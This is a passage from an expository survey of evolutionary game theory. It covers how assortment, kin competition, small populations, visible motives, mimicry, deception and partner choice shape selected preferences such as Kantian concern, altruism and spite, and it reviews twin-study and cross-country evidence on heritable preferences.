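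Ariel Rubinstein suggested another example to Alger and Weibull. Two people earn money only if they take different jobs, in which case the better job pays 2 and the worse one pays 1. A traveller arrives in a country where everyone insists on the better job and so earns nothing. A selfish or altruistic traveller will take the worse job, which gives the local partner 2. A pure Kantian will choose the strategy that would be best if both people followed it, which is to take each job half the time. The Kantian's partner earns only 1 on average, and would rather have met the selfish traveller. Boris van Leeuwen and Alger have since tried to distinguish Kantian concern from altruism in the laboratory.

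Two pure Kantians would also do poorly here if nothing distinguished them, because they would pick the same job half the time and average 0.75 each. If they could use a public coin toss to decide who took which job, they could average 1.5 each.

### How the trait is inherited

Theodore Bergstrom found Kantian behaviour among siblings in 1995, in a model where individuals inherit strategies instead of preferences. According to Alger and Weibull, his results depend on how the trait passes from parent to child. If offspring are clones of a single parent, a stable strategy must be an equilibrium between players with κ = 1. If offspring have two parents and one copy of the gene is enough to produce the trait, κ is ½, and Bergstrom called the behaviour "semi-Kantian".

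A recessive trait appears only in individuals with two copies of the gene, and for such traits Bergstrom derived a more complicated motive:

(3/5) · π(x, y) + (1/5) · π(x, x) + (1/5) · π(y, x).

The first two terms are familiar, and the third is plain altruism, since π(y, x) is the sibling's payoff. The third term arises because some carriers of the gene do not show the trait. A rare recessive trait appears mainly in families where each parent has one copy. A quarter of their children have two copies, half have one and a quarter have none. Half of all the copies are therefore in children with one copy, who behave like everyone else. These carriers gain when a sibling with the trait treats them well, which helps the gene to spread.

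To check the weights, let the mutants play x and the residents y. Every child in these families has a one in four chance that a given sibling shows the trait. The average payoff per copy of the gene is

½[¼π(x, x) + ¾π(x, y)] + ½[¼π(y, x) + ¾π(y, y)].

The gene spreads if this exceeds π(y, y), the ordinary residents' payoff. Collecting the terms in π(y, y) on one side and dividing by ⅝ gives Bergstrom's formula.

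The mixed motive makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where siblings still cooperate a third of the time, but it does in the game of conventions. A dominant gene for choosing A can invade a population that chooses B, because its carriers average 1.5 instead of 1. With a recessive gene, A is worth only 3/5 of a unit under the formula and B is worth 1, so A cannot invade even though it is the better convention. Relatedness alone therefore does not determine how siblings will treat each other.

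### Where assortment comes from

Shared ancestry is not the only source of assortment. Alger and Weibull consider business students who choose partners after graduation. Suppose a school has classes of 100, and a teacher's new course changes the ethics of 40 students in one class. If half of all partnerships are between classmates, a student with the new ethics has a chance of about 0.2 of ending up with a partner who shares them:

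½ × 39/99 ≈ 0.2.

In the prisoner's dilemma this is too little to produce any cooperation. But where people can choose how much to contribute, even a small κ can matter. In Alger and Weibull's example of a shared project, each partner contributes until the cost of contributing a little more equals 1 + κ times the benefit it would bring to one person. A κ of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a 20 per cent increase in that benefit.

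The example also shows that seeking out similar people does not by itself create assortment. If the new course had changed only one student, that student could not have met anyone else with the new preference, however much classmates kept together. Assortment depends on whether a new preference spreads among people who tend to meet each other.

The right index may also differ between activities. If people can tell the activities apart, Alger and Weibull expect the same person to show strong Kantian concern at home and little in the market. They expect a similar difference if people can see group membership but not motives. If the students know who their classmates are, the index between classmates is 39/99, or about 0.39, and classmates cooperate about 13 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The index between graduates of different schools is zero, and they always defect against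 each other. Alger and Weibull suggest that language, religion and nationality could work the same way, but acknowledge that such applications may be controversial.

In all these cases the index comes from outside the model, and people cannot choose partners for their character or leave bad ones. If they could, the index would depend on the preferences it is supposed to explain. To predict how much people will care about one another, a researcher must therefore first measure or justify the index, since almost any degree of Kantian concern from 0 to 1 follows from some assumption about who meets whom.

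### Competition between relatives

Relatives often compete for the same food or territory, and this can cancel the advantage of helping them. Suppose that every unit of payoff one sibling gains costs the other λ units of fitness, because their offspring compete for some of the same places. An act that costs the actor c and gives its sibling b then lowers the actor's fitness by c + λb and raises the sibling's by b + λc. Applied to these totals, Hamilton's rule favours the act if

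r(b + λc) > c + λb.

If r is ½, c is 1 and b is 4, then without competition the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so selection favours helping. If λ is ½, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 3, so selection opposes helping. When λ equals r, no benefit is large enough to justify any cost. When λ is greater than r, selection can favour incurring a cost to harm the sibling.

This problem is especially serious when individuals stay near their birthplace. Staying makes neighbours more closely related, but it also makes them compete with one another. In 1992 the biologist Peter Taylor showed that the two effects cancel exactly in a standard model of such a population. Evidence that neighbours are related therefore does not by itself show that selection made them care about each other.

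A contest for a fixed prize is an extreme case, since whatever one person gains the other loses, as when two siblings divide an inheritance. Alger and Weibull show that in such contests anyone with κ below 1 behaves exactly like a self-interested person. Each sibling would expect half the prize if both acted the same way, no matter how they acted, so the Kantian term gives them no reason to prefer one act to another.

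*Evolution of preferences in group-structured populations* (Alger, Lehmann and Weibull, 2018) brings this competition into the theory by using Sewall Wright's 1931 island model, in which a population consists of many groups with some migration between them. In later work on such populations, Alger and Lehmann (2023) define the utility function over fitness instead of material payoff, so that it already includes the effects of competition. They find that when motives are hidden, κ tends to evolve to equal the relatedness between the individuals who interact.

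This agrees with the calculation above. With r = ½ and λ = ½, an individual can put a Kantian weight of ½ on fitness yet refuse to give up any food for its sibling. A theorist would call it selfish when measuring payoffs in food, but semi-Kantian when measuring them in surviving offspring.

### Small populations and spite

In a small population, harming others can help a type spread because it lowers the average that the type has to beat. Biologists call an act *spiteful* if it harms both the actor and someone else. Even when individuals meet at random, a lone mutant in a population of ten never meets another mutant, while each resident has a one in nine chance of meeting it. The index of assortment is therefore −1/9, or −1/(N − 1) in a population of N.

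Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler studied a bargaining game in which one player proposes either to divide 2 units equally or to give the other player a small share δ and keep the rest. If the other player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Everyone plays once in each role. Self-interested residents accept any offer and propose the unequal division as long as few people are likely to reject it. A single mutant that enjoys rejecting unfair offers then enters the population.

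Let δ be 0.1. When the mutant proposes, the residents accept and it earns 1.9. When it responds, it rejects the offer and gives up 0.1. A resident always earns 0.1 as a responder, but loses 1.9 as a proposer if it meets the mutant. The mutant's total of 1.9 is higher than the residents' average of 1.79 in a population of ten, but lower than their average of 1.98 in a population of 100.

The general condition for the mutant to gain is

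(2 − δ)/(N − 1) > δ.

Hamilton's rule gives the same condition if r is −1/(N − 1), since rejecting an offer lowers the mutant's payoff by δ and the proposer's by 2 − δ. In this model, rejecting unfair offers gives the mutant an advantage only because it hurts the people with whom the mutant competes. People who reject such offers may nevertheless feel that they are standing up for fairness, and Huck and Oechssler presented the game as an explanation of fair divisions.

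The effect shrinks quickly as the population grows. For games with diminishing returns, Ok and Vega-Redondo prove that once the population exceeds some size, self-interest is stable against mutants that behave differently. The relevant population is the set of individuals whose offspring compete with one another, so it may be much smaller than the species.

### Whether selection produces maximisers

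Hamilton's rule predicts which acts will spread. The biologist Alan Grafen has defended the further claim that selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising their *inclusive fitness*. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have without help from others, plus the number of extra offspring its relatives have because of its acts, weighted by relatedness. If Grafen is right, a biologist can treat an animal as an agent with a known goal and predict its behaviour without tracking its genes.

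In the game of conventions, if everyone chooses B, an individual that adds half its sibling's payoff to its own has no reason to switch to A, because switching alone would leave both with nothing. Yet a rare type that always chooses A will spread among siblings. Hamilton's simple accounting works when each act has a separate cost and benefit, but here the benefit of choosing A depends on whether the sibling chooses it too. In 2016 the philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens examined games between two relatives and argued that organisms need not act as if maximising inclusive fitness when payoffs depend on combinations of acts.

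One possible reply is to restrict what mutants can do. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* considers a mutant that behaves differently from residents only occasionally. Two such siblings will rarely deviate at the same time, so the effects of their acts are nearly additive. Suppose the mutant chooses A on 1 per cent of occasions and B on the rest. Among siblings who choose B, it averages about 0.985, less than the residents' 1, and selection removes it. If every new type differs this slightly, the population keeps choosing B, as an individual that maximised its inclusive fitness would.

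So the disagreement is partly about which mutations can occur. It resembles Schulz's objection that selection works by small improvements and can get stuck. Alger and Weibull's theorem allows a mutant with a taste for any strategy, so a single mutation can produce the jump from B to A. A theorist who thinks desires change only gradually should expect some populations to remain in states that the theorem rules out.

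Lehmann, Alger and Weibull gave a more general answer in 2015 for populations divided into groups, concluding that no simple individual goal emerges in all cases. A mutant's success depends on what its descendants do over many generations and on how often they end up in the same group, which their own behaviour can affect. But if selection is weak, relatedness is nearly independent of the behaviour under study. Individuals then act as if they were combining their own material payoff, the group's payoff if everyone did the same, and a rivalry with their neighbours that comes from local competition.

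The dispute is also partly about terminology. Alger and Weibull describe their utility function, with κ = r, as the average inclusive fitness of a rare mutant. Siblings who maximize this function would switch to A, but siblings who maximize the sum of their effects on themselves and their relatives would not, so the two quantities must differ in this game.

### Reasoning about a relative's choice

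Philosophers have noticed that these two ways of counting resemble two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. They can recommend different acts when your choice is evidence of something it does not cause, such as what someone who thinks like you will choose.

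In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that selection resembles evidential reasoning when like tends to meet like. Selection can then spread an act that earns less than the alternative whatever the other player does. For example, it can favor cooperation among clones even though defecting would bring a clone 2 more units against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, because a clone that defects has a partner that defects too. The average payoff of a rare mutant, (1 − r) · π(y, x) + r · π(y, y), equals what an evidential reasoner would expect from playing y if it thought that its partner had a chance r of making the same choice for the same reason and would otherwise play x.

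Martens has argued that inclusive fitness corresponds to causal reasoning. An individual calculating its inclusive fitness takes its sibling's behaviour as given and adds up the effects of its own act. In Hamilton's simple case, causal and evidential reasoning agree, because both subtract c for helping and add rb. The evidential reasoner adds rb because its decision to help raises by r the chance that its sibling will help, and the causal reasoner adds it as the value of the benefit it gives its sibling. They disagree in the game of conventions, where the evidential reasoner expects 1.5 from A and 1 from B, while the causal reasoner sees that A has no good effects if its sibling has chosen B.

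This makes it harder to say what selection has produced. An individual that wants only its own material payoff, but treats its choice as evidence about its partner's, will behave just like one that reasons causally and has Kantian concern. The behavior could therefore come from an unusual desire or from an unusual way of forming expectations. But if both individuals learned for certain that their partner had already chosen B, the evidential reasoner would choose B as well, while a Kantian with κ = ½ would still choose A.

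## Deriving concern for others when motives can be seen

People may treat someone differently when they can see what he wants. Suppose a thief can take goods worth 10 from someone who would have to spend 15 to get them back. A self-interested victim would let the goods go, so a thief who knows the victim's motives will steal them. If the thief can see that the victim would gladly spend 15 on revenge, he will leave the goods alone, and the victim will keep them without spending anything.

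In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can gain by committing themselves to acts they would otherwise have reason to avoid. A visible desire can serve as the commitment. Frank, and later Güth and Yaari, developed this idea, and in 1998 Güth and Kliemt showed that trustworthiness can be stable if people can observe it. For example, a borrower who would hate to cheat gives up the chance to keep the money, but he gets loans that a known cheat does not.

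### Cooperating only with one's own kind

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, self-interested players always defect and earn 1 each. Alger and Weibull add a mutant that values each outcome at its own material payoff, except mutual cooperation, which it values at 7 instead of 2. When it meets a self-interested resident, it knows the resident will defect, so it defects too. When two mutants recognise each other, they can both cooperate, because each values mutual cooperation at 7 and would get only 4 by defecting.

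If mutants make up a share ε of the population and everyone meets at random, a mutant's average material payoff is

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · 2 = 1 + ε,

while residents earn 1. A mutant averages 1.01 when one individual in a hundred is a mutant and 1.9 when nine in ten are, so it is ahead at every share. It needs no assortment, but its lead is very small at first. Two mutants could also settle into defecting against each other, in which case they would earn exactly what the residents earn.

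A population of these mutants would be easy to exploit. Suppose a newcomer has a visible taste for cooperating exactly half the time. A mutant facing it values cooperating at 3.5 and defecting at 2.5, so it cooperates. The newcomer then averages 3, more than the 2 that the mutants earn from one another. Individuals with a more guarded preference would resist this. They are indifferent between cooperating with someone who is certain to cooperate and exploiting them, but prefer to defect if there is any chance that the other player will. Two such individuals can cooperate with each other, but they defect against the newcomer, which then averages 0.5.

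Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a general result of this kind in 2007 for games with a finite number of actions. They call a strategy *efficient* if no other strategy would earn more when both players used it. If motives are visible and any preference can arise, a population can be stable only if it plays an efficient strategy. If it plays an inefficient one, a mutant can act towards residents as they act towards each other, and earn more than they do when it meets another mutant. Robson introduced this argument in 1990 for inherited strategies, and theorists now call it the *secret handshake*.

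When motives are visible, strangers can therefore move from convention B, which earns them 1 each, to convention A, which earns them 3 each. If one individual in a hundred is a mutant that follows B with residents and A with its own kind, mutants earn 1.02 on average, while residents earn 1. Once everyone follows A, no mutant can do better. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that an efficient strategy is stable if it is also the only best reply to itself in material payoffs.

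When players have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, several outcomes may be efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, find that with two roles, an efficient outcome is stable if each player would lose by changing strategy alone. This condition is not always enough with three or more roles, because mutants in several roles can change their behaviour together, and a mutant may recover in some matches what it loses in others.

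### Visible aggression

A visible commitment to aggression can also pay. In the hawk-dove game, two players contest something valuable, and each either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove):

| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| You play hawk | −1 for each | 4 for you, 0 for the other |
| You play dove | 0 for you, 4 for the other | 2 for each |

When two self-interested players meet, each plays hawk with probability ⅔ in the symmetric equilibrium and gets ⅔ of a unit on average. A mutant that visibly loves fighting would always play hawk. A self-interested player who sees this gives way, since it gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, and the mutant gets 4. The mutant loses 1 only when it meets another committed hawk.

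If committed hawks make up a share μ of the population, they earn 4(1 − μ) − μ on average and self-interested players earn ⅔(1 − μ). These payoffs are equal when μ is 10/13. Hawks do better below that share and worse above it, so selection leads to a mixture of 10 committed hawks for every 3 self-interested players. Both types then earn only 2/13, or about 0.15, less than a quarter of what everyone earned before the hawks appeared.

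In 1995, Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull found mixtures of this kind in a model that allows only self-interested individuals and individuals committed to a single act. The mixture would not last if the model allowed more types. A mutant that played dove with its own kind, but otherwise behaved like the self-interested players, would earn 2 instead of ⅔ when it met its own kind, and would gradually replace the self-interested players.

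### How a partner's response shapes concern

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked how much weight selection would put on another person's payoff when people can choose how hard to work. Two partners choose efforts x and y, and the one who chooses x earns

π(x, y) = (b − x)x + cxy,

where c is between −1 and 1. If c is positive, each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, so each has reason to work harder when the other does. Economists call such efforts *strategic complements*. If c is negative, each has reason to work less when the other works more, and the efforts are *strategic substitutes*.

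Suppose an individual puts weight λ on its own payoff and 1 − λ on its partner's. This is the same preference as wanting one's own payoff plus α times the partner's, where α = (1 − λ)/λ. If residents have concern α, a resident whose partner works x does best, by its own lights, to work

y = [b + c(1 + α)x]/2.

Each extra unit of its partner's effort therefore changes the resident's effort by k = c(1 + α)/2. A mutant that meets a resident earns the most material payoff at the effort where

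b − 2x + cy + ckx = 0.

The last term is what the mutant gains because the resident responds. The mutant, however, maximises its own utility. If its concern for its partner is α′, it chooses the effort where

b − 2x + cy + cα′y = 0.

The two conditions agree when α′y = kx. For the residents' concern to be stable, the best mutant must be identical to a resident, so that α′ = α and x = y. This gives α = k, and therefore

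α = c/(2 − c) and λ = 1 − c/2.

In a stable population, people value a partner's payoff at exactly the rate at which the partner's effort responds to theirs. (Alger and Weibull print α as c/2, which does not match the λ they report. If c is 0.5, α is ⅓, not ¼.)

The table compares a self-interested population with a stable one when b is 12:

| | Complements (c = 0.5) | Substitutes (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
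| Stable weight on own payoff, λ | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Stable concern for the partner, α | 0.33 | −0.2 |
| Effort: self-interested, stable | 8, 9 | 4.8, 5 |
| Payoff: self-interested, stable | 64, 67.5 | 23.04, 22.5 |
| Highest payoff from equal efforts | 72 | 24 |

Selection produces altruism with complements, making everyone better off than in a self-interested population, and spite with substitutes, making everyone worse off. Bester and Güth did not allow λ to exceed 1, which ruled out spite, so they concluded that self-interest was stable when c was negative. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) removed the restriction and found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters.

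A single altruist among self-interested residents shows how the advantage arises. Let c be 0.5 and the altruist's α be ⅓. The altruist's partner sees that the altruist will work hard and raises its own effort from 8 to about 8.2. The altruist earns 64.3, slightly more than the 64 that residents earn from one another. The partner earns even more, 66.9, but this hardly helps the residents as a group because they rarely meet an altruist. If the altruist's motives were hidden, its partner would still choose 8, and the altruist would earn only 63.6.

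Alger and Weibull conjecture that the source of food could therefore have influenced how altruistic people became. Hunting large animals usually requires teamwork, in which efforts are complements. Gatherers may get in one another's way when food is scarce, which makes their efforts substitutes. The conjecture applies only if people could judge one another's motives.

If partners are also related, the two sources of concern combine. For full siblings, with an assortment index of ½, Alger and Weibull's condition gives an α of about 0.77 in the game with complements and 0.23 in the game with substitutes. α would be exactly 0.5 if neither sibling's effort affected the other's best choice. A brother's visible concern might therefore be more than three times as strong when efforts are complements as when they are substitutes, even though relatedness is the same.

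### Why pure self-interest is almost never stable

Other visible biases can have the same effect as altruism or spite. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game with smoothly varying choices, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias is better for an individual than none. If motives that earn higher payoffs spread faster, the population will therefore not settle at pure self-interest.

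A bias affects an individual's payoff by changing both its own effort and its partner's. A self-interested individual already chooses the effort that is best for itself, so a slight change in that effort barely lowers its payoff. The change in its partner's effort usually matters much more. In the game with complements, an individual with an α of 0.01 loses about 0.0005 by working too hard, but gains about 0.02 from the extra effort of a self-interested partner.

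In one of their examples, individuals in the same game are overconfident, meaning that they overestimate the return to their own effort. Some overconfidence is stable whether the efforts are complements or substitutes. An overconfident person works harder, which leads the partner to work harder if efforts are complements and less if they are substitutes. The overconfident person benefits in both cases. When b is 12, the stable error is about 9 per cent of b if c is 0.5 and about 5 per cent if c is −0.5.

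The theorem does not cover all-or-nothing choices such as those in the prisoner's dilemma, where a slight bias may change nobody's behaviour. It also gives no prediction where a game has many equilibria close together. It rules out pure self-interest but does not determine which bias will replace it, and that bias could as easily be spite as kindness.

The same reasoning applies to firms. In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd asked what goal two competing owners should reward their managers for pursuing. Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose one owner bases the manager's pay 70 per cent on profit and 30 per cent on sales revenue, and lets the rival know. This manager makes 28 units, the rival cuts back to 16, and the first firm's profit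 rises to 448 while the rival's falls to 256.

The rival's owner has the same incentive. When both use the 70–30 contract, neither gains by changing it, but each firm makes 24 units and earns only 288. Both owners would be better off if neither could use such contracts, while customers pay 52 instead of 60. Alger and Weibull take this as a warning about Friedman's argument that firms must approximately maximise profit to survive, since a manager who maximised profit would lose ground to a rival known to care about sales. The contract helps only if the rival knows about it. If the rival did not know and still made 20 units, the first firm would make 26 and earn 364, less than it would have earned by maximising profit.

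### The problem of mimics

People cannot publish their desires the way a firm can publish a contract. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, therefore considers mimics the main difficulty with models in which motives are visible.

In a population that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone earns 2. A mimic that looks like a cooperator but wants only material payoff defects and earns 4. A mimic can also gain by faking aggression. In the hawk-dove mixture, a mimic that looks like a committed hawk earns 4 whenever a self-interested player gives way to it. When it meets a real hawk, it backs down and gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by fighting. It averages 12/13, six times as much as anyone else.

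As mimics spread, people have less reason to trust the display, and its advantage disappears. In their handbook chapter, Robson and Samuelson make this point about facial expressions, which economists often cite as evidence that people can read one another's motives. Both the expressions and their connection with real feelings evolved, and mimicry is common among animals.

The objection is much weaker when nobody can gain by faking. In a population that follows convention A, a mimic that switched to B would earn nothing instead of 3. The secret handshake could therefore bring a population from B to A, and A would survive even if the signal later became unreliable. Mimicry is mainly a problem for desires that require a sacrifice, such as the desire to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma or to carry out a threat that also harms the one who made it.

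### Seeing motives some of the time

Motives may be visible in only some encounters. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a chance p of seeing the other's motives, and mutants cooperate only when they recognise another mutant. When two mutants meet, each cooperates with probability p, and they average

1 + 2p − p².

This is more than 1 whenever p is greater than zero, and it is already 1.19 when p is 0.1. Tu and Juang give an example in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive p. But the advantage is tiny while the mutants are rare. If one individual in a thousand is a mutant and p is 0.1, mutants earn only about 0.0002 more than residents, so they would lose this advantage if looking for signs of the other player's motives reduced their payoff even very slightly.

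These calculations assume that people who see a motive see it correctly. *A note on evolution of preferences* considers signals that carry almost no information. Mutual defection is then stable again, as is every other outcome in which each player would lose by acting differently, no matter how often the signals arrive. A rare but reliable glimpse of someone's motives can therefore undermine self-interest more than constant but unreliable signals.

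Moderate errors in seeing motives need not restore self-interest. In Heifetz and colleagues' example of overconfidence, people see one another's bias with a random error of limited size, and the population still ends up overconfident. Heifetz and colleagues also point out that people may adjust to one another without seeing motives. If partners work together for many rounds, each can respond to how hard the other has been working, and in many games this leads to the same result as knowing the other's preferences. A mimic gains little in that case, because it has to do the work it pretends to enjoy.

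### When deception is costly

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin 2019) lets the ability to deceive evolve along with desires. Each type combines a utility function with a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences.

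Heller and Mohlin find that in nearly all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception is easy and has a low cost. Individuals of the same level of sophistication cannot deceive one another, so the most sophisticated ones can still use a secret handshake. Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on how the gain from deviating from it compares with the *effective cost of deception*. For each level of sophistication, they divide its extra cost by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated opponents, and the effective cost is the lowest of these ratios.

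In a milder prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and defecting against a cooperator gives 3, so the gain from defecting is 1. If the extra sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and works half the time, the average loss per success is 0.6. This is less than the gain from defecting, so cooperation is not stable. If it works only a quarter of the time, the loss per success rises to 1.2, and cooperation can be stable. This also requires some way to keep a defector's payoff below 2, which the other player can do here by defecting in return.

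When deception reduces fitness too little, mutual defection is not stable either, because it is inefficient, and the population may never settle down. This conclusion assumes that equals see each other's motives perfectly, although Heller and Mohlin also study a version with less visibility. They also use a single number for the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception. If the two could evolve separately, good liars might not recognise one another, and the secret handshake would be harder to perform.

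### Choosing partners

People can also protect themselves by leaving bad partners. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, assume that two people will leave their current partners whenever both would rather be with each other, and that partners can coordinate using something like a coin toss. They then ask which preferences lead their holders to earn at least as much as people with any rival preferences.

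Self-interest can fail this test. In the prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested partners can only defect, and finding new self-interested partners doesn't help. Wanting the highest total payoff for the pair can also fail. In the earlier example, two people earn money only if they take different jobs, one paying 2 and the other 1. Someone who cares only about the total is content to take the worse job every time, because the total is 3 either way. A self-interested partner can therefore take the better job every time.

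Wang and Wu find that a preference can succeed when it ranks outcomes by total payoff first and one's own payoff second. People with this preference insist on an efficient arrangement, but among efficient arrangements they want the one that gives them the most. Someone who always has the worse job can leave, join another person with the same preference and toss a coin for the better job, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.5. Partner choice therefore produces a fair division even though nobody in the model wants fairness.

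This preference loses its advantage in many games when motives are hidden, because someone who accepts an offer to form a new pair may be an exploiter. Wang and Wu find that another preference, which they call *parochial efficient*, still succeeds. Its carriers get utility only when paired with their own type, and in those pairs they want the highest total payoff. Carriers paired with another type are willing to make offers that might attract the wrong people, since they get no utility from their current partners either. They end up in groups that play efficiently, and on average they earn at least as much as any competing type.

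The previous models of hidden motives took assortment as given, but in this model it results from what people want. This result depends on a strong assumption about how easily people can find new partners. Wang and Wu assume that searching does not lower anyone's payoff and that everyone has correct beliefs about what kinds of people carry each visible label. The concern for others that survives is also narrow, since a parochial individual puts no value on any arrangement with an outsider, however much it would produce.

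### Learning what others want

Visible motives are useful only to those who can interpret them, so selection can also act on the ability to work out what others want. Psychologists call the broader ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. In a model Robalino and Robson published in 2016, this ability helps in unfamiliar situations. An individual that has learned what another prefers can use this knowledge in games that neither has played before, whereas one that repeats whatever has worked in a given game has to start again when the game changes.

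Predicting choices from preferences can require learning far less than memorizing the choice made in each game. Suppose one player chooses between two options, each of which leaves the other player a choice between two outcomes. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 14,535 such games if all four outcomes must differ. The first player can predict the second's choice in all of them by knowing the second's preference between each of the 190 pairs of outcomes, and many of these preferences follow from others if they are consistent. Adding one outcome creates 3,420 new games but only 20 new pairs. The advantage therefore depends on players facing new games, since trial and error or a fixed habit would do just as well if the same few games recurred for generations.

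Erik Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson tested this ability in an experiment published in 2017. People played games in which they could use another player's choices to predict that player's later ones, and they did so with varying sophistication. The experimenters compared performance with measures of autism, and Robson and Robalino present the results as evidence that the two are connected. They treat a lack of theory of mind as a key part of autism. The connection suggests that the games measure something psychologists already recognise, but it cannot show that the ability spread because it helped our ancestors in unfamiliar games.

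Inferring desires from choices also makes mimicry harder, because a false choice usually lowers the mimic's payoff, while a false expression may not. Suppose a mimic defects once against a cooperator in the original prisoner's dilemma, and everyone who hears of it defects against the mimic from then on. The mimic earns 4 in the first meeting and 1 in each later one, while a cooperator earns 2 every time. Both have earned 6 after three meetings, and then the mimic falls behind. A self-interested individual that understood this would cooperate for as long as others were watching and it expected enough future meetings. Observers could not then tell its motives from those of a real cooperator, and selection would not favour either until a meeting came that nobody else would hear about.

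## Checking a derived desire against evidence

A selection model shows that a desire would have spread if the model's assumptions had held. Only other evidence can show that people have the desire and that selection is the reason. Theorists often start from a known fact, such as steep short-term impatience, and look for a past environment that would have produced it. They will usually find one if they can choose the environment freely.

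Four tests help to separate an explanation from a story fitted afterwards:

- It predicts something that the theorist did not use to build it.
- Researchers can measure the ancestral conditions it assumes.
- The trait is heritable.
- Learning and culture do not predict the same thing.

The dislike of shared risks does fairly well on the first test, because the theory came before the laser experiment and economists had little other reason to look for the effect. It does less well on the fourth, since people who had learned to enjoy beating others might make the same choices. By contrast, Robson started from the known fact that lottery prizes had grown with wealth, and explained it by a concern with status. His explanation may be right, but that fact can't be used to test it.

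### Evidence about the past

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Vromen argues that an evolutionary scenario should specify the problem our ancestors faced, the alternatives available, the abilities those alternatives required and the standard by which selection favored one over another. He complains that Robson does not try to show that the problems he describes ever arose. In one of them, an individual chooses repeatedly between gambles, and a better gamble occasionally appears. Vromen finds it hard to believe that this describes life more than 20,000 years ago.

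The model assumes that our ancestors had few chances to try each option and met new options often enough to matter. The options need not have been literal gambles. These assumptions can be investigated, but Vromen is right that the mathematics provides no evidence for them. He rejects the separate complaint that Robson argues in a circle by using economic theory to justify economic theory. Robson applies the theory to the outcome of selection, and some other kind of agent could have turned out to leave more descendants.

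The account of patience can only partly be checked against evidence. Researchers can estimate ancestral death rates from those of modern foragers, but the catastrophes that Robson and Samuelson add to the account may have left no trace.

### What heritability can show

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. In the simplest calculation,

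heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

Correlations of 0.25 and 0.15 would therefore give a heritability of 20 per cent. David Cesarini and colleagues got about that figure in 2009 for both risk taking and giving, using experiments with Swedish twins. Andrey Anokhin and colleagues reported in 2011 that the heritability of patience among American adolescents was 30 per cent at age 12 and 51 per cent at 14.

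Genome-wide studies measure DNA directly and usually give lower estimates of genetic influence. In 2018 Sandra Sanchez-Roige and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in patience among about 23,000 people. A 2019 study by Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues, with more than a million participants, linked 99 regions of the genome to willingness to take risks, but a score that combined the effects of variants across the genome predicted less than 2 per cent of the variation between people. Caution seems to depend on a great many genes with tiny effects rather than on any single gene.

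These figures describe differences among people in a particular population, not how much of a desire comes from genes. If selection had given everyone the same inherited fear of heights, the heritability of that fear would be zero, because genetic differences could not explain why some people were more afraid than others. A low figure therefore does not refute an evolutionary explanation. A high figure shows that there is genetic variation for selection to act on, but not whether selection has acted or in which direction. The twin method also assumes that identical twins are raised no more alike than fraternal twins, which is questionable.

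Heritability helps test Heller and Nehama's claim that a single genetic type produces both cautious and bold people. If all the variation arose this way, identical twins would be no more alike than fraternal twins. The twin results suggest that some of the variation is genetic, so their account cannot explain all of it. The larger, non-genetic part could reflect the hedging they describe, but it could equally reflect experience or measurement error.

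### Differences between populations

In 2018 Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, and the willingness to return favours and to punish. Average preferences differed substantially between countries, but people within the same country differed much more.

In 2020, Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke and Falk compared the national averages with the history of human migration. They found that preferences tend to differ more between populations whose ancestors separated longer ago. They estimated the time since separation from differences in genes and languages.

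The genetic data here measure how long ago populations separated, so they do not show that the preferences are genetic. Populations that separated earlier have had longer to diverge in religion, law and family life as well as in their DNA, and any of these could have changed what people want. Their preferences could also have drifted apart by chance, without selection. The finding does not indicate which population should be more patient, so it cannot favour one model of patience over another. The 76 countries form 2,850 pairs, but these share far fewer separate histories, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

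In 2016, Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argued that people became more patient where giving up food or effort now brought farmers larger harvests later. They found that countries with higher potential crop yields before industrialisation now score higher on measures of long-term orientation. To test whether patient people had simply moved to good land, they also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed what could be grown in places where people already lived. The relationship between potential yields and patience still held.

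Galor and Özak found a similar pattern among the children of immigrants, who grow up in one country with parents from another. This makes present conditions a less likely explanation, but parents pass on both genes and habits, so the finding doesn't separate the two. Galor and Özak attribute the result to a mixture of selection, adaptation and learning.

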